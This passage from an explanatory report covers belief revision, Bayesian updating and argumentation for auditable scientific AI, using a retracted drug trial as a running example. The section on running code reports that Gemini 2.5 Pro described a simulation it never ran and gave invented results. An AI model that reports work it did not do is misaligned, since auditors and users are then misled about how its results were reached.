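Together, the three sentences suggest that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that it is in Brazil. If compatriots are people born in the same country, any two of the sentences are consistent with this news, but all three are not. To be consistent, the person must give up at least one sentence, but logic does not determine which.

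AGM represents a state of belief as a belief set K, which contains every logical consequence of its own members. In symbols, K + φ is expansion by a sentence φ, K ÷ φ is contraction and K * φ is revision. Because K contains all its own consequences, expansion also adds whatever follows from φ and K together, and contraction removes enough other beliefs that φ no longer follows. The Levi identity, which *ZX-Calculus* (2026) gives as the link between the three, builds a revision out of the other two:

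K * φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ

To add a claim φ, the program first gives up the denial of φ and then adds φ. A retraction requires only the first kind of step, giving up a belief. The program should contract by S, the claim that the trial's data are sound, without adding the claim that the drug fails.

AGM has six basic postulates for revision and two more for revising by a conjunction:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
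|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * φ = Cn(K * φ) | The result contains all its own consequences (Cn) |
| Success | φ ∈ K * φ | The new sentence ends up among the beliefs |
| Inclusion | K * φ ⊆ K + φ | Revision adds nothing beyond φ and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K * φ | If φ conflicts with nothing, no belief goes |
| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K * φ | A possible new sentence never leads to a contradiction |
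| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, K * φ = K * ψ | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K * (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K * φ) + ψ | Learning φ and ψ together gives nothing beyond revising by φ and then adding ψ |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then (K * φ) + ψ ⊆ K * (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ fits with the result of learning φ, the two routes agree |

Success is the hardest of these postulates to accept in science. A physicist who sees an impossible reading often does better to suspect the instrument than to believe the reading. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, answers real-world counterexamples in general by arguing that the postulates describe rational revision, so a revision that breaks them is irrational. That answer seems inadequate for the physicist's case. More plausibly, AGM applies after somebody has decided to accept the new sentence,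 and that decision needs its own method.

The postulates still allow many revisions. To pick one, AGM theorists rank beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant the believer is to give them up. If the two birthplaces come from official records and "compatriots" from gossip, the third sentence is the least entrenched and should go. Logic limits the ranking. For example, a sentence must be at least as entrenched as anything that implies it, because nobody can drop "the drug slows the disease" while keeping "the drug slows the disease and is safe".

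Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts. An auditable system needs to record and justify the ranking like any other premise, because two programs with the same beliefs and evidence can reach opposite conclusions if their rankings differ.

### Belief sets forget reasons, and belief bases keep them

A belief set contains both premises and conclusions and does not distinguish between them. A belief base is a smaller, usually finite, collection of the sentences that the system holds in their own right and uses to derive the rest.

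In the running case, one base might contain S and "if S, then H", while another contains the same two sentences and H itself, because a separate laboratory has confirmed it. Both bases have the same logical consequences, so they correspond to the same belief set. When the journal retracts the trial and the system removes S, H no longer follows from the first base but still follows from the second. An AGM contraction of the belief set has to give the same answer for both bases, so it is wrong for one of them.

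Belief sets also have trouble with AGM's recovery postulate for contraction, K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ, which requires that removing a sentence and adding it back restore every original belief. In the encyclopedia's Cleopatra example, someone believes a novel's claim that she had a son and a daughter, then gives up the belief that she had a child. If they later learn that she did have a child, they would have to believe in both the son and the daughter again. With a belief base, the system can discard the novel's claim permanently.

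Truth maintenance systems are closer to belief bases, which separate premises from conclusions, but their justifications also record which premises led to which conclusion.

### What exact revision costs

Deciding whether one sentence follows from others can mean checking every way of making their basic statements true or false, and *n* statements allow 2ⁿ combinations. One combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false refutes the inference, but nobody knows a method that always avoids an exponential search. Computer scientists call the hardest problems of this type co-NP-complete. According to Almeida and Casals, exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case.

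The amount of computation needed depends on the method of revision. In 1992 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied how hard it is to decide whether a sentence follows from the revised beliefs under several methods. They showed that for most of these methods the problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above co-NP. Informally, even a program that could test any set of sentences for consistency in one step might have to search through exponentially many ways of giving up beliefs.

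Doyle's and de Kleer's systems avoid much of this computation by doing less logical inference. De Kleer's justifications have the form "if these statements hold, so does that one", with no negation and no "or" in the conclusion, and a program can follow such rules quickly. The problem solver has to find the inferences, and the truth maintenance system has only those it receives. A practical auditable system will usually have to limit its inference in the same way, and it should record which consequences it looked for.

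### Revision as an argument

Recent work connects belief revision to argumentation, in which a program represents the reasons for and against a claim as arguments that attack one another. In *Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI*, Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu (2025) prove that one simple form of belief base revision gives the same result as a construction from arguments.

Full-meet revision finds every group of old beliefs that is consistent with the new fact and to which no other old belief can be added without contradiction. It then keeps only the beliefs that all the groups share. In the Massaguassú example there are three such groups, each with two of the original sentences. No sentence is in all three, so the person is left with only the new fact and has given up three beliefs when giving up one would have been enough. In the argument version, each argument is a minimal consistent set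 of sentences, and arguments that contradict each other attack each other. Rienstra and colleagues disable attacks that come from old beliefs alone, so the new sentence is always accepted. The positions that remain match the three groups.

The advantage is that a user can see the competing positions and which conflict removed a belief. The result is a theorem about one very cautious method, and Rienstra and colleagues did not test whether such explanations help people. *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (2025) handles the entrenchment ranking that full-meet revision lacks. Its model tests beliefs against a growing stock of derived consequences and reaches a final set of beliefs only in the limit of that process.

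*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) suggests using argument to decide whether a revision is warranted, then AGM to determine how to carry it out. This would also answer the worry about Success.

### Asking language models for the justifications

All these methods need someone to supply the justifications, and ordinary text seldom states them in full. Telling a language model about the retraction and letting it revise its own conclusions would avoid that need, but may be unreliable. In *DERELAB* (2026), which tested models that are no longer the strongest, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the updates that weakened a conclusion, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed only 20.3% of the time. *DeltaLogic* (2026) made small changes to the premises of logic problems and found that some small models repeated their old answers while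 others defaulted to "uncertain".

Other researchers therefore keep the beliefs in a store outside the model. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) describes one such system, Kumiho, as applying AGM-compliant revision to an agent's memory. *AutoResearch* (2026) keeps a ledger of research claims, each listed with the sets of evidence sufficient to support it, much like de Kleer's labels. If a researcher rejects a piece of evidence, the ledger withdraws any claim left without a complete set. The ledger has no out-lists, so it cannot hold a claim "unless someone retracts the trial", and no nogoods, so it cannot record that two assumptions conflict.

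Finding dependencies that nobody has written down is harder. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system that looks for them in an agent's history. In the paper's example, an agent notes that a user is free on Friday afternoon and concludes that a 3pm meeting is possible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, which contradicts the note, but doesn't mention the meeting. An agent that corrects only the note may still book the meeting.

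For each possible link, StateGraph uses a language model to judge whether the later belief would still hold if the earlier one did not and everything else stayed the same. It withdraws the later belief only if the answer is no and no independent support remains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote 50 test cases and scored how accurately each system identified the beliefs that needed revision. StateGraph beat their reconstruction of a rival memory system by 6.9 percentage points for consequences one step away and by 26.0 points for those three or more steps away. This pattern would be expected if tracking dependencies helps, but the test is small and comes from the system's designers. Chang and Chang use a similar search and check in TRACE, and acknowledge that it may miss some implicit dependencies.

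*NAQD Env* (2026) tests the same ability for actions, such as sending a clinical document after the permission to share it has lapsed. The agent has to suspend the actions that have lost their support, carry on with the others, and resume the suspended ones once someone has fixed the problem. The benchmark scores useful work as well as safety, because otherwise an agent could score well by stopping everything.

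In the test closest to the drug case, *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) used Claude Sonnet to build a network of claims from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. The step that created each item had to supply a "receipt" listing alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient by itself to support the item. Removing a source then took at most 21 milliseconds and no further use of the model.

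Choudhary checked the receipts by deleting the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what was left. One round deleted the retracted papers, and another deleted every statement that used a type of relation judged unsound. Rebuilding the network without the retracted papers would not have shown what depended on them, because two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

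| What the receipt was for | Receipts that agreed with the check, after the retractions | After removal of a type of relation |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that two names mean the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| A whole summary, with one list for all its sentences | 33% | 36% |
| A single sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

The receipts for whole summaries failed because evidence for one sentence could keep the whole summary in place. Only six summaries gave a clear result after the real retractions, but the pattern held in ten rounds of random deletions. In those rounds, 41% of summary receipts wrongly kept content that had lost its support, compared with 18% of receipts for matching names.

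The receipts were useful despite these errors. Deleting only the claims taken directly from the retracted papers left unsupported content in the results of 28% of searches. Following the receipts cut this to 0.8%, and also deleting every summary that had used a retracted paper cut it to 0.4%. However, the check can miss unsupported conclusions, because the model may reach them again from its training data even if none of the remaining papers supports them.

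Choudhary's receipts also cite statements in particular documents, so they would cause the same mistake in the running case. The second paper on the drug trial has no retraction notice, so H would stay in the network if a receipt listed that paper as an alternative source. The program could withdraw H only if the receipt named the trial.

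## How should a degree of belief move with evidence, and can language models do it?

A label or a receipt can show that a claim still has support, but not how strongly to believe it. This matters because evidence that justifies a larger trial may be too weak to justify a prescription. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct degree of belief after each piece of evidence if it is given the right numbers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text that could help them estimate those numbers, and recent experiments test whether the models can also combine the numbers correctly.

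### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 therefore means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

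where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and ¬H means that H is false.

In the running case, H is the hypothesis that drug D slows disease X. The prior odds are 1/4 and the first paper has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the posterior odds are 1 and the probability is 0.5. A program that mistakes the second paper for a new trial multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches a probability of 0.8. The correct ratio for the second paper is 1, because anyone who has read the first already knows what the second will report, whether or not the drug works.

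| Point in the case | Correct belief in H | Belief if each paper counts as a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After the first paper | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the second paper | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| After the retraction | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last row shows what happens if the mistaken program removes only the paper with the retraction notice. The program ends at 0.5, as if one sound trial remained.

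To undo an update, a program needs the likelihood ratio it used or the original list of evidence. The current probability isn't enough, because 0.5 could have come from a prior of 0.2 and a favourable trial, or from a prior of 0.5 and no evidence.

### How a network avoids the double count

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the drug case, an arrow runs from H to the trial's result, and arrows run from the result to each paper. No arrow runs directly from H to a paper, so a paper can affect belief in H only by changing the program's probabilities for the result.

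If papers always report results accurately, the first paper establishes the result and the second adds nothing. If papers sometimes misreport results, the probability of H is slightly below 0.5 after the first paper, and the second can raise it a little. But no number of papers about this trial can raise it above 0.5, the probability of H when the result is certain.

Representing the retraction requires one more variable, S, which is true if the trial's data are sound. Suppose that one trial in ten is unsound, and that an unsound trial reports a benefit 80% of the time whether or not the drug works. A sound trial reports a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and about 13% of the time if it doesn't. Averaged over sound and unsound trials, a favourable report has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, which gives the ratio of 4. Once the retraction shows that S is false,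 both probabilities are 0.8, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of H returns to 0.2.

Both papers stay in the record, and the retraction is added as evidence about S. The calculation assumes that trials of useless drugs are no more likely to be unsound than trials of effective drugs. If researchers fabricate data more often when a drug fails, the retraction is also evidence against H, and belief in H should end below 0.2.

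Heckerman and Horvitz, the critics of MYCIN's rules, met the same problem on a larger scale in Pathfinder, a program they built with the pathologist Bharat Nathwani to diagnose diseases from lymph-node tissue. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. An early version assumed that the findings were independent of one another given the disease, so it double-counted findings with a shared cause. A later version used a Bayesian network to record which findings depended on which. The expert would have had to judge about 75,000 probabilities for this network, but Heckerman devised a way of grouping diseases that reduced the total to about 14,000.

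### Why exact answers can take too long

A network of *n* yes-or-no variables describes 2ⁿ possible situations. The diagram stores their probabilities compactly, but an exact answer to a question can still require adding up a huge number of them. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

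Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some basic statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied. In the network, each statement becomes a fair coin toss, each condition becomes a variable that is true when the tosses satisfy it, and a final variable is true when all the conditions are. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

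This result concerns the worst case, and a laptop can solve the drug network instantly. Medical networks can be much harder. QMR-DT turned the disease profiles of INTERNIST-1 and its successor into a network of about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Many diseases can cause the same finding, and the work in one exact method roughly doubles with each additional finding a patient has. Ten such findings require about a thousand terms, and 40 require about a trillion. Programmers therefore often use approximations, such as drawing random samples from the network. To rerun a sampled calculation, an auditor needs the number of samples and the random number generator's seed.

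### What the rule leaves to judgement

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. After the same trial, someone who started at 0.05 should reach 0.17, and someone who started at 0.5 should reach 0.8. Double counting also produced 0.8 from a prior of 0.2, so an auditor who sees only the final number cannot tell whether it reflects a high prior or double counting. A prior can come from experience, such as the share of similar drugs that turned out to work, but someone has to decide which drugs are similar.

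The likelihood ratio is also a judgement. To get it, someone must estimate how often a trial would report a benefit from a drug that doesn't work, which depends on chance, the trial's design and what journals publish. Suppose five teams each ran a trial like the one in the example, and only teams with favourable results published. If the drug worked, at least one favourable paper would almost certainly appear, but there would be a 67% chance of one even if it didn't. For a reader who learns only that such a paper exists, the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 4.

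A hypothesis and its denial together cover every possibility, but scientists usually compare several specific explanations. If a program scales their probabilities to add up to 1, it assumes that one of them is true. Suppose three possible diagnoses start out equally likely, and a test result has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.0001 under each of the others. The first then has a probability of 0.83, even though the result was very unlikely under all three.

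A program can reserve some probability for "none of these", but Bayes' rule then requires the probability of the result under that option, which nobody can calculate for theories not yet thought of. Leaving the option out is worse, because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An auditable record should therefore include the list of hypotheses, any probability reserved for "none of these", and the likelihoods before scaling. If those likelihoods are all tiny, the list may be incomplete.

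### Betting against a language model

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether language models can handle probabilities, and then whether they can update them. The first test uses an argument that the philosopher Frank Ramsey made in 1926. Suppose exactly one of two things will happen, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first happens, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay out $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and someone can construct one whenever a person's probabilities break the basic rules.

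The researchers tested three such rules, with ten scenarios for each, mostly questions about politics and markets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three when it answered related questions in separate conversations:

| Rule | One answer | The related answer |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
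| An event cannot be less likely than a narrower version of it | Nvidia's shares close below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | They close below $140: 90% |
| Different wordings of one event must get the same probability | Direct conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When the three models were asked related questions in separate conversations, their answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions came in one conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, failed in one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs to apply them to. An agent that reads papers over many sessions would therefore need its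 earlier probabilities included in each new prompt.

The rates across conversations probably overstate the problem. The test counted any difference, however small, as a failure, and the models' answers contained some randomness, so a model could have failed even when asked the same question twice. One pair of questions also asked whether courts would "block" some postal-voting restrictions and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, which are not quite the same thing. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered 35% and 65% about Taiwan would pass whatever the real chance of a blockade.

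### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidates, and after each answer it drops those that no longer fit and adds new ones. Strict Bayesian updating would not allow the additions, but no model can list every animal at the start.

Nobody has a table of how likely each animal is to get a "yes" to each question, so the researchers asked the model for these probabilities, one animal and one question at a time, and combined them using Bayes' rule. The result is what the model should believe if those probabilities are right, so the game tests whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other.

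The researchers invented ProteinWorld, a task with a right answer that is independent of the model. The model chooses from six experiments to work out which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. The names are made up, so training data cannot help. The prompt states the prior, how each class's hidden properties vary, and how each experiment responds to them.

The researchers ran each game 40 times and compared every model with two Bayesian programs. The first program used the evidence that the model had collected, so the comparison isolated the model's errors in updating. The second chose its own questions or experiments, so the comparison showed how much those errors hurt the model's performance, because a player with poor beliefs also makes poor choices about what to find out next.

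Five openly available models first played the games without writing out any reasoning before giving their probabilities. All did badly at both games. By the end, the probability they gave to the true answer was on average at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian program's, which the paper describes as a loss of at least 30% in final success. The weaker models almost never identified the animal.

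A smaller ProteinWorld example shows the error the better models made. Four proteins started out equally likely, and a measurement ruled out two. The measurement was about 29 times as probable for one of the remaining proteins as for the other, so the correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B ranked the two correctly but treated strong evidence as weak, giving probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357.

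With reasoning turned on, Gemma wrote out the formula, calculated each likelihood and gave 0.967 and 0.033. It matched the Bayesian program across the ProteinWorld test, and its updates in 20 Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The other two models with a reasoning mode also improved greatly. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or came from models that reached their length limit before finishing. The models also often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words.

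### When the model needs to run code

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the hidden properties affect one another in ways that leave no exact formula for the likelihoods. A common approach is to simulate each protein many times and count how often it produces the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and named this method without a hint. But it could not run code, so it described a simulation it had not run and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced varying quantities with their averages and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation with a million samples per protein.

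| Who calculated, and how | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reasoning only | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemini, told not to simulate | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, reasoning and code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Bayesian program | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |

The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be sampling error, since the Bayesian program also used simulation. Over all 40 games, Gemini with code matched the Bayesian program.

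An auditor who read only Gemini's account of its reasoning might have accepted the invented simulation, because it named the right method. The harness's log would have shown that no code ran. When Gemini had Python, its program fixed the random seed, so someone else could rerun it and get the same numbers. Gemma did not invent results; it detected that it had no way to run code and went straight to a rough calculation.

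ProteinWorld tests only part of what a scientist has to do, because the prompt supplies the prior, the likelihoods and a complete list of hypotheses. A model that calculates the posterior exactly from these inputs may still misjudge how often a useless drug produces a favourable trial.

### Does the model still need a strict harness?

Earlier researchers assumed that language models could not update beliefs reliably, so they left most of the calculation to ordinary software. In BED-LLM, a 2026 harness that plays 20 Questions, the model proposes animals and questions, then judges how likely the answer to each question is to be "yes" for each animal. The software combines those judgements and works out which question would be most informative.

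Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM, a strict harness, and compared it with a single prompt that asked the model to follow the whole procedure by itself. The prompt matched or beat the harness with three recent reasoning models. They conclude that such strict harnesses may no longer be necessary. They still recommend keeping an explicit belief state, a stored list of hypotheses and their current probabilities, so that beliefs stay coherent across conversations and people can inspect them. They leave building such a system to future work.

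The comparison measured how often each method identified the animal, but that is only one purpose of a harness. BED-LLM's software receives every likelihood as a separate number, so an auditor could change one and recalculate the posteriors. If the model does everything internally, an auditor can't do this unless the prompt also requires the model to record the likelihoods. A stored list of posteriors would not be enough to remove the effect of retracted evidence.

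### Beliefs that lag and drift

Other studies have found less coherent updating, mostly in models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). These models had only learned to continue text, so the study measured the probabilities they gave to different continuations. In one example, it measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after seeing a sentence about liking social observers. It also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence after each author's name.

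Those probabilities imply how far the odds should move, and the researchers compared this with how far they did move, using a logarithmic scale. The correlation between the two rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Larger models were generally more coherent, but a high correlation shows only that stronger evidence tends to produce larger changes, which can still be the wrong size. All the models changed the odds too little, and those in the paper's summary table changed them less than half as much as they should have. If the best of these responded to the drug trial in the same way, its belief in H would rise from 0.2 to about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

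In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tracked the beliefs of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss over longer interactions. The models played games in which they had to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy. The researchers asked the models what they believed and also trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to read the hidden fact from the models' internal activity. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons, so an auditor who relies on a stated probability may miss information that the model has.

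The beliefs read by the probes followed Bayes' rule fairly well at first but less well later. The correlation between actual and correct updates fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of a simple repeated game, and by the third turn of a card game and a word game. In the repeated game, Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later too small. The probes also recovered the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between, although under Bayes' rule the order of equally informative moves should not matter.

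A coherent believer should also not change its mind without new evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeatedly asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question, with its previous answers in view. On average, its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five of its own independent answers at the start removed most of the drift. A probability that an auditor takes from a model's first answer may therefore differ from the one the model would settle on.

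These results are compatible with the success in ProteinWorld. In their main experiments, Sobotka and colleagues instructed the models to reply with only the letter of their move when playing the game, whereas Gemma and Gemini could work through the calculation. But ProteinWorld allowed only six experiments, and the best model in 20 Questions stayed consistent for about ten questions. A research agent may have to weigh hundreds of results, far more than the tests with reasoning covered. Until someone tests longer sequences, it would be safer to recalculate important beliefs from the stored evidence than to let a model adjust its last answer.

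### Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, wants to train a system to hold probabilistic beliefs from the start. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed its design, Scientist AI, in 2025. LawZero describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version with an Explainer and a Predictor. The Explainer suggests statements that might account for the data, and the Predictor estimates each statement's probability. The system answers a question by averaging over a sample of these statements.

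Before training, another component rewrites the source material to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time, and the claim becomes an unknown whose probability the Predictor must estimate. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The Predictor could treat that record as certain and still give the claim a probability near zero.

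This separation suits the drug case because each paper becomes a record that its authors reported a benefit, and a single underlying fact can explain both records. But the Explainer has to suggest the right fact. The design requires it to consider whether each reported claim is true, so it would consider whether the drug works. If it did not also suggest that both papers describe the same trial, the Predictor could still count them as separate confirmations.

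When the system uses the Explainer, it can show the statements behind its answer. The probabilities of those statements feed into the answer, so the statements are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor may contain information it cannot express in words. The system can also answer without the Explainer, in which case it has no such statements to show.

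The theory deals with missing hypotheses by assuming that the system can express a correct model of the world. Bengio and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because the system's language includes computer programs of any length. In practice, an answer averages over only a small sample of statements, so the Explainer can still leave out the true explanation.

LawZero's main purpose is safety. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from learning to distort probabilities to influence people. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but that limit depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate directly. They argue that both should be small.

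The 2026 paper reports no trained system. It lists what the rewriting component must do but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves testing it to future work. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. LawZero calls the system's predictions transparent, auditable and verifiable, but these properties are still goals.

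### BEWA

*BEWA* (Wright, 2025) proposes a system that would give each scientific claim a probability and adjust it according to who made the claim and whether others have replicated it. An author's record supplies between 60% and 90% of a new claim's prior, and retractions lower that author's score. A replication counts for more if its methods are independent of the original's, so the second paper on the drug trial should add little if the system recognises the overlap. Wright presents BEWA as a formal design and leaves many of its weights to be set by later benchmarking. Some of its steps are also hard to justify as Bayesian. For example, the formula for replications adds a bonus to the probability of a claim, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. An auditor could trace the bonus to a particular replication but would still have to ask why it was that size.

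## How can conflicting evidence be weighed in the open?

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and experts often cannot supply one. They find it easier to point out that one finding undermines another, or that a study does not apply to a particular patient. Formal argumentation starts from objections like these. A program stores the arguments and the links between them as a graph, called an argumentation framework, and applies a fixed rule to decide which arguments to accept or how strong each one is. Someone who disagrees with the result can challenge a single argument or link.

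### Attack and defence

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines a framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on the attacks, not on what the arguments are about.

Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I blames A's government for blocking peace talks by not recognising I's government (argument i₁). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either (argument a). I then objects that A's government is a terrorist government (argument i₂), which would justify not recognising it. Arguments i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a.

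The most cautious rule first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Dung calls the result the grounded extension. Here nothing attacks i₂, so the program accepts it. It then accepts i₁, because i₂ attacks a, the only attacker of i₁. If A denied the terrorism charge and I had no answer, the program would accept only the denial. It would leave i₁ and a undecided, because they attack each other.

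A less cautious rule selects the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves. Dung illustrates the difference with Richard Nixon, who was a Republican (so presumably not a pacifist) and a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist). The cautious rule accepts neither argument, while the less cautious one gives two defensible positions. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule the program used.

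Han, Xiong and Ma apply the cautious rule to fact-checking in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026). One question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article below it described a tear caused by vomiting. A model scored the article's passage as more credible than the headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the program let the passage attack the headline and not the reverse. A language model wrongly answered yes from the sources alone, but answered no when it was also given the credibility scores and the list of accepted sources.

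In the invented drug trial, each paper is an argument for hypothesis H, that drug D slows disease X. Including the second paper causes no error at first, because one accepted argument is enough to support H. The retraction is another argument, which attacks the first paper. If nobody has recorded that the retraction also attacks the second paper, that paper stays accepted, and so does H.

### Adding strengths

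Dung's rules do not distinguish a strong argument from a weak one. In a quantitative bipolar framework, each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before the program considers any other argument. Arguments can support one another as well as attack one another. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced DF-QuAD, a widely used rule for calculating each argument's final strength.

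The program begins with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strength is simply their base score. For any other argument, it combines the strengths of the attackers into one number, *v*ₐ, and those of the supporters into another, *v*ₛ. Both use the same formula:

F(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂) … (1 − *v*ₙ)

With no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding number is 0. If the argument's base score is *v*₀, its final strength is

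*v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) when the attack is at least as strong as the support, and

*v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) when the support is stronger.

A claim's strength therefore moves part of the way to 0 when attack outweighs support, and part of the way to 1 when support outweighs attack. DF-QuAD removes the jumps that Rago and colleagues describe under an earlier rule, where adding one very weak supporter could raise a claim with very strong attackers from 0 to a fairly high strength.

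For the drug trial, suppose H has a neutral base score of 0.5, each paper has a base score of 0.6, and the retraction has a strength of 0.9.

| Arguments in the graph | Combined support for H | Strength of H |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| One paper | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 |
| Both papers, entered separately | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.92 |
| One paper, attacked by the retraction | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53 |
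| Both papers, with the retraction attacking only the first | 1 − 0.94 × 0.4 = 0.624 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.624 = 0.81 |

The fourth row gives 0.53 instead of 0.5 because the retraction's strength is less than 1. These strengths are not probabilities, so a claim at 0.8 need not be true 80% of the time. The final score can also hide a conflict. If one trial supports H at 0.9 and another attacks it at 0.9, they cancel out and H stays at 0.5, as if nobody had studied the drug. The graph shows the difference, so an auditor should look at both the graph and the score.

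### The double count returns

Rago, Čyras and Toni's *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* gives DF-QuAD's formula for two supporters as *v*₁ + (1 − *v*₁)*v*₂. MYCIN used the same formula to combine certainty factors, so the result for the same two papers is again 0.84. The graph makes the mistake easier to see, because the papers appear as two separate supporters, but the formula cannot correct it.

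The best repair is to enter the trial as a single argument and list both papers as its sources. H then rises to 0.8 and falls to 0.53 after the retraction. Drawing an attack from the retraction to each paper separately works less well, leaving H at 0.56, because the program still adds up the remaining support from the two papers.

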